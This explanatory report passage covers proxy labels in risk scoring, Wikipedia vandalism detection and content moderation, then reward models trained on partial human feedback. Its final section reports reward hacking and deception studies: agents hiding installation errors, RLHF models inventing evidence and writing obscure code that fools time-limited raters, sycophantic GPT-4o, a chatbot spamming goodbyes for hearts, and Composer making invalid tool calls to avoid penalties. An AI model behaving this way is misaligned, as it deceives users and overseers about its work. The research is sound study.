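With 400 cases, the standard error is 0.044 for the narrower score in the example and 0.049 for the direct one. Because both scores are tested on the same 400 people, the standard error of the difference between them also depends on how similar the scores are. If the scores are uncorrelated, it is about 0.067, and if the true difference is 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.07 to 0.33. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

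So 400 cases are usually enough to choose the better score in the example, but not when the two scores predict the outcome about equally well. If their correlations with the outcome were 0.30 and 0.35, and the scores were unrelated to each other, designers would need about 5,300 cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. They may not need that many, since choosing the wrong score would worsen the outcome by only 0.09 standard deviations.

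Designers could avoid the straight-line assumption by measuring the average outcome of the top tenth directly. But the top tenth of a sample of 400 is only 40 cases, so the standard error would be about 0.15 standard deviations, twice the error from using the correlation. Rare outcomes are even harder to measure. If 1% of people have the disease, a sample of 400 will include about four people with it, and one more or fewer could change the result.

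The sample must not include cases used to train either model. Comparing many targets on one sample also makes the best one look better than it is. If ten scores all had a true correlation of 0.25 and independent errors, the best of them would appear to have a correlation of about 0.32. Measuring that score again on a second sample would correct the overestimate.

A large archive of company experiments can contain little information. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) ranked 69 candidate proxies using 262 past experiments. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the true outcome was real, and a few experiments had so much influence that, for the typical proxy, the archive held only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments. Proxies also looked better when they were measured on the same customers as the outcome, because the two measurements shared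 sampling errors. In a test of how well one ranking method's choices would have guided later decisions, the measured benefit was 0.562 when decisions and results came from the same customers and 0.249 when they came from different customers.

### What one correlation hides

A score that works in only one of two groups can have the same overall correlation with the outcome as a score that works equally well in both. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same averages and spreads, but the score's correlation with the outcome is 0.60 in the first and 0.10 in the second. The overall correlation is 0.35. Selecting the top 10% by score takes equal numbers from both groups, but the average outcome of those selected is 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in the first group and only 0.18 above it in the second. Groups can also differ in average outcome at the same score, as Black and White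 patients did when health costs were used as a proxy for illness. Designers need to check each group separately, but 400 cases may include very few people from a small group.

The formula also assumes that every extra unit of the outcome is worth the same and that only the selected cases matter. These assumptions suit a program with a fixed number of places, but not a hospital deciding whom to send home. If a hospital sent home 1,000 untested patients from the lowest tenth of the occlusion model's scores, about 27 would have a serious cardiac event within a month. For this decision, a designer should count missed cases at the intended cut-off and weigh them against unnecessary tests. A score with a lower correlation could be better if it leads to fewer of the more harmful mistakes.

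Designers measure the correlation between score and outcome before people start to act on the score, and it can change afterwards. Doctors may test different patients once they have the score, fraudsters may learn to avoid it, and training another system to score highly can weaken the correlation. A new random sample of 400 each year would usually reveal a fall from 0.35 to 0.15, but would probably miss a fall to 0.30.

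## Content moderation: reverts, removals and reports used for harm

The outcome of interest in content moderation is harm to readers, which leaves almost no record. Developers of moderation models usually train on records the platform already has, and the most complete of these is the log of what moderators removed. A platform could instead draw a random sample of posts each year and have people judge how harmful they are.

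### What platforms record

| Record | Which items have one | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal or revert | Every item | Harmful items that nobody noticed |
| User reports | Items that a reader saw and chose to report | Harm that readers tolerate, enjoy or scroll past |
| Reviewers' verdicts | Items that a report or a program sent for review | Everything that never reached the queue |
| Appeals | Removed items whose authors objected | Wrong removals that authors accepted, and all harm left up |
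| Harm to readers | Hardly any | Nearly everything |

A removal log looks complete because every post has a value, but "not removed" can mean either that a moderator approved the post or that nobody looked at it. For a harmful post with features $x$,

$$P(\text{removed} \mid \text{harmful}, x) = P(\text{reviewed} \mid \text{harmful}, x)\times P(\text{removed} \mid \text{reviewed, harmful}, x).$$

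A model trained on removals learns which content moderators review as well as what they object to, much as a model trained on diagnosis codes learns which patients doctors test.

Whether users report a post depends on who reads it. Members of a group devoted to hate speech have little reason to report it, and people in a political dispute may report an opponent's harmless posts.

Appeals reveal harmless posts that moderators took down, but not harmful posts that they left up. Feedback about models can be lopsided in the same way. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe how editors of the Italian Wikipedia listed harmless edits that a model had flagged. Within hours they noticed that the model treated "ha," Italian for "has," as laughter. Vandalism that a model misses is harder to collect, because no flag points editors to it.

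Even when a platform corrects a harmful item, it may not know how the item affected readers. In 2017 a vandal edited the entry for Bulgaria in Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to Wikipedia and many other services. iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was the pop song "Despacito" (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, 2025). Wikidata's edit history contains the false entry but not how many people heard it.

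### Volunteers' judgments of damage

Wikipedia's edit history is public, and its developers have tried training models on both reverts and human judgments of damage. Edits appear immediately, and the English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 a day. Volunteers called patrollers check recent edits and revert the bad ones, which restores the earlier version of the page. Every edit can therefore be labeled as reverted or not.

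Editors also revert for reasons other than damage. They undo their own mistakes, and in "edit wars" two sides repeatedly undo each other's work, so a vandal may revert the person who removed the vandalism. Some damage also stays up because nobody has noticed it.

The Wikimedia Foundation designed ORES, its scoring service for Wikipedia and its sister projects, to let volunteers define what the models predict. When the existing records were unsuitable, volunteers labeled a sample of edits themselves. They saw each edit without information about who had made it, which reduced the risk that they would judge newcomers more harshly for the same work.

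Patrollers told the developers that they wanted to respond differently to vandals and to people who had broken a rule by mistake. The labeling form therefore distinguished damaging edits from edits made in bad faith, and the team trained a separate model for each. A record of reverts would not distinguish a newcomer's well-meant but unsourced sentence from an insult. With separate models, the newcomer's sentence might get high scores for both damage and good faith, and a patroller could then explain the rule instead of issuing a warning.

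The English damage model was trained and tested on 19,445 labeled edits, of which 743 were damaging. Its AUC was 0.923. At a threshold that caught about 75% of the damaging edits, patrollers could skip 88% of all edits, though only about one in five of the edits they reviewed would be damaging.

The labelers could not see who made each edit, but ORES also used information about the editor as an input, and its models still penalized anonymous editors. Editors soon complained of bias. To investigate, the developers changed the editor's details on every test edit to those of an anonymous user and left the edit itself unchanged. An early linear model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, but a model built from many small decision trees could still separate damaging edits from harmless ones. Changing the type of model fixed much of the bias, so the labels were not the problem here.

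### Learning from reverts in 47 languages

Collecting volunteers' judgments takes a lot of work, and each language edition of Wikipedia needs its own, whereas reverts are available in every edition. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained a single model on 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022, then tested it on edits from the following week. They excluded edits by bots and removed reverts that another editor had immediately undone, to limit the noise from edit wars.

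A language model scores the text that an edit adds, removes or changes. A second model combines those scores with other details, such as the size of the edit, to predict whether someone will revert it. The researchers compared versions with and without information about the editor to the ORES damage models, in the languages ORES covered.

| Model | AUC for reverts, all edits | AUC for reverts, anonymous edits | Rate of flagging anonymous edits, relative to registered users' edits |
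|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every anonymous edit | 0.75 | 0.50 | – |
| ORES damage model | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20.0 times |
| New model without editor information | 0.84 | 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| New model with editor information | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.5 times |

The new model was clearly better than ORES at predicting reverts, but it had been trained to predict them, while ORES had been trained to predict damage. If ORES flagged a damaging edit that no patroller had noticed, the test counted this as a mistake. Scoring the UK Biobank anemia models on later diagnoses had the same flaw.

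The figures on anonymous editors also don't show which model is fairer. Patrollers had reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as registered users' edits, and the researchers treated a ratio close to 7.9 as ideal. By that standard, the version with editor information (9.5) is much better than ORES (20.0). But patrollers usually see who made an edit. If they revert harmless anonymous edits more readily, the 7.9 partly reflects their bias, and a model that matches it will repeat that bias. Separating the bias from a real difference in edit quality would require people to judge a random sample of edits without seeing the editors' names.

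Adding information about the editor raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 overall, but only from 0.78 to 0.79 among anonymous edits. Most of the gain therefore came from telling anonymous and registered editors apart, or from ranking registered users' edits better. Wiki operators who worry about driving away newcomers might reasonably leave out editor information and accept the lower AUC.

Patrolling also varies between languages. In the training data, editors had reverted 1% of edits on the Esperanto Wikipedia and 27% on the Hindi one. Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in vandalism, because languages with more anonymous edits tended to have more reverts. But a wiki with few patrollers will also have few reverts, and a model that takes the language as an input will learn to predict less damage there.

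The main advantage of training on reverts is that the model can cover more languages. In languages that ORES did not serve, where the alternative was no model, the new model predicted reverts with an AUC of 0.873, about the same as elsewhere.

### An expert check on Wikidata

Two years later, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues built a similar model for Wikidata, using edits made between September 2021 and September 2023. Wikidata stores facts as short statements, such as one made up of a country, the property "anthem" and a song title. The researchers turned each edit into text so that one language model could process edits to both facts and descriptions.

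Raw reverts were a poor label here. Filtering out edits that people had reverted themselves and edits involved in edit wars removed 57.7% of the edits originally marked as reverted. Vandalism in languages other than English also lasted more than twice as long as vandalism in English. Recent edits in those languages are therefore more likely to include vandalism that is labeled acceptable because no one has reverted it yet.

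On the last three months of edits, the new model had an AUC of 0.924 for reverts. Patrollers using it would have to review 29% of edits to find 99% of those that editors reverted, compared with 55% using ORES.

The researchers then checked whether this advantage remained when they compared both models with a person's judgment. An experienced editor marked 1,000 edits, chosen across the full range of both models' scores, as "keep," "revert" or "not sure." On the 755 edits with a definite answer, the new model's AUC was 0.932, and the interval for ORES was 0.879 to 0.892.

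The test on 755 edits is better evidence than the test on reverts, because it doesn't penalize a model for finding vandalism that patrollers missed. The reported intervals look too narrow for a sample of that size, perhaps because the researchers' resampling method drew 10,000 edits at a time, but an AUC gap of almost 0.05 is still unlikely to be chance. The result depends on the opinions of one editor, who decided whether to revert each edit, not how much harm it did. Because the sample covered all score levels roughly evenly, the AUCs may also differ from those on ordinary edits, most of which are harmless.

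The two models differed in design and inputs as well as labels, so the check doesn't show that reverts are a better label than volunteers' judgments. ORES relied mainly on details about the edit and the editor, with only basic checks of the content. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to train the same model on each kind of label and score both versions on judgments by people who couldn't see who made the edit.

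Among registered users, the gap in AUC between new and experienced editors was 0.193 with ORES and 0.096 with the new model. A version of the new model that ignored who made the edit reduced the gap to 0.027. The researchers still chose the version with editor information because it was more accurate overall and could work even when details of the content were unavailable.

### The models Wikimedia runs

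Aaron Halfaker, who had led development of ORES, objected when Wikimedia began moving to models that predict reverts. On the Wikitech-l mailing list in September 2023, he argued that a revert is a poor signal of damage and that patrollers need to distinguish vandalism from honest mistakes. He also said that in preliminary results the new models did significantly worse than the older ones for patrolling the English Wikipedia, but he gave no figures.

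Wikimedia's engineers replied that their small team could not keep hundreds of separate models up to date, and that most of the older ones had never been retrained. Chris, a member of the team, added that after several years the one-model-per-wiki approach had reached only about 33 of some 330 wikis. Both sides could be right, because a large wiki with many volunteers may be better served by a model trained on their judgments, while a small one may never collect enough labels to train one.

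The foundation kept the older models online but stopped developing them. Some older ORES models were still running in late 2025, according to *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. As of July 2026, the foundation had separate streams of scores for three models that predict reverts: one for Wikipedias in any language, the multilingual model, and one for Wikidata. The Wikidata stream went live that month, according to Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions*.

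The model for all languages uses information about editors. Its documentation, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, warns that the model may be biased against new and anonymous users and recommends using the multilingual model for anonymous edits in the 47 languages it covers.

These scores can trigger reverts as well as guide patrollers. Automoderator, an optional tool for wikis, automatically reverts edits with high scores. According to a notice drafted on Wikimedia Phabricator for a November 2025 update, administrators could use the multilingual model and set its threshold anywhere from 0.85 to 1. The notice recommended starting high, such as at 0.99, and lowering the threshold while checking for mistakes.

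On the Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT reverted every edit that ORES scored above a low threshold. Confused editors complained until the community audited the program's mistakes and an administrator blocked it. Unless developers exclude automatic reverts from future training data, the next model will also learn from an earlier model's decisions as if people had made them.

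### Estimating what moderators left up

A random sample can reveal how much harmful material moderators missed, just as it can reveal undiagnosed illness. If reviewers judge $n$ randomly chosen posts and find that a share $\hat p$ break the rules, the 95% confidence interval for the true share, known as the prevalence, is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Estimating the share of rare violations requires a large sample. If the true share is 1%, estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 judgments. Facebook samples views rather than posts, so a harmful post seen by a million people counts as much as a million harmful posts seen by one person each. This measures harm better than counting posts does, but it still treats every view of a violation as equally bad.

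Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) measured missed violations on Reddit in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They used a model and human reviewers to look for violations of eight widely accepted norms in the 97 most popular communities. An estimated 6.25% of comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020–2021 broke at least one of these norms, though the confidence intervals overlap. Moderators had removed about one in twenty violating comments in the first period and one in ten in the second.

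A model trained on Reddit's removals would therefore count at least nine out of ten violating comments as acceptable. The violations it did learn from would also be unrepresentative. Personal attacks were the most common kind, but moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove political provocation and misogynistic or vulgar comments.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes reporting precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Ordinary accuracy would be almost meaningless when violations are rare, because if 1.9% of posts break the rules, a system that never flags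 anything is 98.1% accurate.

Precision is cheap to estimate because reviewers only have to check flagged posts. Recall also depends on violations among the posts that the system did not flag, which are usually far more numerous. Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million posts, and 9,000 of these break the rules. Reviewers then judge 10,000 of the other 990,000 at random and find 100 violations, which implies about 9,900 in total. Recall is

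$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+9{,}900} = 48\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 53%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia reduce the number of judgments needed by using a classifier to divide the unflagged posts into groups, then sampling more heavily from the groups where violations are more likely. Suppose a classifier puts 90,000 posts in a group where 10% are violations and the other 900,000 in a group where 0.1% are. Judging 5,000 from each group would narrow the interval to about 45% to 51%. Simple random sampling would need roughly three times as many judgments for the same precision. If the results are weighted by group size, a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

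The method treats the reviewers' judgments as correct. If their rules leave out some kind of harm, a platform can report high recall and still miss that harm.

### A machine label for every comment

Language models can now judge every comment at little cost, so a platform no longer has to rely on the comments its moderators happened to see. Researchers will soon need a replacement for Perspective, the Google service they have mostly used to score comments for toxicity, because it shuts down at the end of 2026. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether ratings from language models would lead to the same conclusions as ratings from people.

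One study used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each rated by several people, usually four. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% met this threshold. Given the same question as the raters, Claude Haiku 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, labeled about 22% as toxic.

Many of the extra flags came from the word "you." Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in otherwise identical comments, Haiku often changed its answer. It called "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy" toxic, but not the version with "they."

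This bias can produce a false conclusion about how conversations develop. People deep in a thread address each other more often, so Haiku flagged deeper replies more often. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. Replacing every "you" in a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of the difference between the two trends.

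Yue and Vance derive exactly how a labeler's errors affect such a trend. Let $b_H$ be the trend in the human labels and $b_M$ the trend in the machine labels. If the machine flags a share $t$ of toxic comments and a share $f$ of non-toxic ones, then

$$b_M = (t-f)\,b_H + s_f + s_t,$$

where $s_f$ and $s_t$ measure how much the machine's false and true positives vary with depth. If its errors have nothing to do with depth, both terms are zero and the trend merely shrinks.

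Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread, and a classifier flags 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic comments at the top level, and this error rate rises by one percentage point with each level of replies. Measured toxicity will then rise by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate is constant.

A standard correction divides the machine's trend by $t-f$, which was about 0.46 for Haiku. This raises the trend from 0.93 to roughly 2.0, when it should have been slightly negative. The correction reverses the shrinkage but also magnifies the errors that depend on depth.

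Better agreement with the raters did not reliably remove the distortion. When the researchers made seven language models flag as many comments as the raters did, the two that agreed best with the raters, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, distorted the trend most. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse, and so did showing it the comment each reply answered.

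The bias would also affect comparisons between platforms. In 74 pairs of news sites, the raters' labels clearly showed which site had the larger share of toxic comments. Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

As with a hospital's risk model, the remedy is to keep the machine's predictions and correct them with human labels from a random sample. Yue and Vance choose comments for human review with known probabilities, favoring those that affect the trend most and those whose labels are hardest to predict. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. In simulated audits, their confidence intervals remained reliable with as few as 250 labels. PPI++ gives every comment the same chance of selection, and in some cases its intervals contained the right answer only 55% of the time.

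The human labels also depend on how much context the raters see. The original raters saw each comment on its own and called 7.2% of a subset of 9,903 replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Civil Comments, the commenting platform that the news sites used, had rejected 4.4% of the comments that the original raters considered non-toxic. The raters' instructions described toxic comments as likely to make someone leave a discussion, but the labels do not record whether anyone left.

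## Reward models trained on feedback from people who see part of the result

The Civil Comments raters who saw only the replies called six times as many of them toxic as raters who also saw the comments being answered. People who rate an AI system's work can also lack important context. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding agent may run dozens of commands and report only the last result. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from such raters, and how a system trained with that reward model will behave, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

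### How a hidden error earns a reward

Let $s$ be everything that happened during a task, $G(s)$ its true value to the user, and $o(s)$ the part a rater sees. The rater has to guess the rest. If $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events $s'$ after seeing $o$, the rater will value the result at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

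A reward model learns to predict which of two results people prefer, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program. A successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2, because the user may lose hours before discovering it. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so silence can mean either success or a hidden failure. A rater who takes silence to mean success with probability 0.8 values it at

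$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.4.$$

An agent whose installation fails therefore gets a reward of 0.4 if it hides the error and −1 if it doesn't. The agent benefits from hiding the error as long as the rater thinks the chance that an installation succeeded when no error appears is more than one in three.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of mistake a rater can make about a result, the overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$:

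$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

In the example, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 2.4 and underestimates a silent success by 0.6. Averaging these errors over everything an agent does gives $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The researchers then compare the policy with the one that is truly best for the user:

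- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ than the best policy and looks better to the rater. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ than the best policy but is worth less to the user. The agent spends too much effort proving that it did well.

Their theorem concerns a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best. If the truly best policy looks worse to the rater, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the rater. The reason is short. If $J$ is a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the rater, then

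$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so it must have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$.

Both problems can occur in the installation example. Suppose half of installations succeed, and the agent can also print a full log. The log proves that an installation succeeded, but it lowers the value of that success from 1 to 0.7 because the user has to scroll through it.

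| Policy | True value $J$ | Value to the rater $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\bar E^+$ | $\bar E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors only | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hide errors | −0.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Print everything | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the rater's preferences produces an agent that hides errors, the worst of the three for the user. If the developers make hiding impossible but the rater is still suspicious when the agent prints nothing, the agent will print everything, although showing only errors would be better. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

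A rater who knew which policy had produced each log would avoid these mistakes on average, since silence from an agent that never hides errors means success. Knowing only how often silence means success isn't enough to avoid them. If the agent always hides errors, half of its silent logs are successes, so a rater who knows this will value silence at −0.5, which is still better than −1.

### What developers can recover by modeling the rater

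Developers could try to work backward from the rater's choices to the true values. Suppose they know exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log. The choices then reveal that silence is worth 0.4 to the rater, but not the two values behind that number. If a visible failure is fixed at −1, every choice is consistent with any pair of values for which

$$0.8 \times \text{success} + 0.2 \times \text{hidden failure} = 0.4.$$

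The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 2. An agent trained on the second pair would try to fail silently.

In general, Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of values $G$ and $\tilde G$ produce the same feedback exactly when $\tilde G = G + G' + c$, where $c$ is a constant and

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o.$$

The ambiguity is the set of possible differences $G'$. In the paper's model, a task's value is the sum of rewards for its steps, and $G'$ must also have this form. This constraint can remove the ambiguity, because the same step may appear in other logs where the rater can see more. A second rater with the same values but different beliefs could also help. If this rater believes silence means success half the time, silence is worth −0.5 to them, and the two raters' equations together give 1 and −2. When no ambiguity remains,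 a small mistake about the raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values.

The researchers tried this in two simple simulated tasks with an artificial rater. In one, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. In the other, the agent has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library.

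| Chance that the installation works, and the rater's belief about a silent log | Best action | Ordinary reward model leads to | Modeling the rater's beliefs leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; rater thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10%; rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
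| NumPy, 50%; rater thinks success is 90% likely | Install, short log | Stop | Install, short log |
| NumPy, 50%; rater thinks success is 10% likely | Install, short log | Install, long log | Install, short log |

Modeling the rater's beliefs led to the best action in three of the four cases, and the ordinary method never did. The belief model's one failure, in the first row, came from ambiguity. The second row had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck.

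The second row also shows that suspicious raters do not solve the problem. The installation was unlikely to work, so the agent should have stopped, but the rater would have mistaken the lack of output for a hidden failure. A less suspicious rater rewards the agent for hiding errors. In the CUDA task, an ordinary reward model favors hiding errors unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%.

This method would be much harder to apply to real raters, because developers would have to know what each rater believes, and people don't hold a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only the features that affect the result's value, such as whether the program works.

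### Raters who run out of time

A rater can also miss something visible because there isn't time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens and answered questions on them by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They could run the programs on their own tests.

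The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

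| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. After training, the raters in the first row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Even before training, they did little better than guessing, which suggests that three minutes was too short for the task. Raters with more time or an easier task would probably be harder to mislead.

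After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The program the model wrote before this training passed 58.3%, but raters more easily recognized it as wrong.

Another experiment suggests that the reward is the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and raters accepted far fewer of the wrong outputs. Giving the people who supply the training labels more time may not be enough, though. The judgments behind the first row came from people with no time limit, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted still rose by 24 points.

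Both models had only seven billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later work found similar weaknesses in reward models themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models used as judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. The researchers looked for the source of such preferences in the training data of popular reward models. Further training on examples designed to counter these preferences reduced the average skew by about 10 percentage points, or roughly half.

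### Rewards from thumbs and hearts

Companies can also collect feedback from users of their products. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings had contributed.

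The tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will score better on a test of their approval, no matter how many people take part.

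In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such a reward at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message to leave a heart, called a Love reaction. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions, counting every message without one as a negative case. They then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight it received, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from users.

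| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often left a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart originally, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

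The reward model predicted its target very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta had not trained on this reward, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for properly refusing a request. As with health costs, accurate predictions of the label were no evidence that the label measured what people needed.

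### Who leaves feedback

Ratings can also mislead because few users leave them. Let $q$ be the share of answers that satisfy users, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leaves a rating. If those who do rate are sincere, the share of positive ratings is

$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}.$$

If 83% of answers satisfy users but dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating, only 34% of ratings will be positive. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with these two percentages, although the 83% is a corrected estimate. Ratings would also be 34% positive if only 34% of answers satisfied users and everyone was equally likely to rate.

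Their correction groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, including those without ratings. This helps if users rate some topics more often than others, but if dissatisfied users rate more often within a topic, the method also needs assumptions about response rates. The researchers tested it on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would respond. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, compared with 22 to 33 for the corrected estimate without those assumptions and 4 to 13 with them.

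Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get these assumptions from its own feedback, using how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how far thumbs-down ratings outnumber them. But the second figure depends on answer quality as well as on who responds. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would be safer, if most of them reply.

Actions such as copying an answer are more plentiful than ratings, but selection affects them too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even when they like it. A reward model that treats uncopied answers as bad will therefore favor the kinds of answer that people copy. Wang and colleagues jointly estimate how likely people are to like an answer and how likely they are to copy one they like,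 and report more accurate reward models on three datasets with simulated copying. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has already correctly divided the uncopied answers into liked and disliked, which can't be done from copying data alone.

Unlike a patient's illness, an AI system in training can also change which cases get a label. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a coding model that the company Cursor updates as often as every five hours using feedback from its users. Cursor at first discarded cases where Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those cases never produced a negative reward.

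Suppose a success earns 1, a failure −1 and a discarded case 0. An attempt with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call, which is discarded, is the better choice, as it is whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't count questions as failures, because they are sometimes the right response. It noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and adjusted the reward.

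### Ratings after the consequences are known

Even if every user left a rating, some would approve of answers they later regretted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could disempower users in ways they would regret, and found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The higher rate may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings or a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

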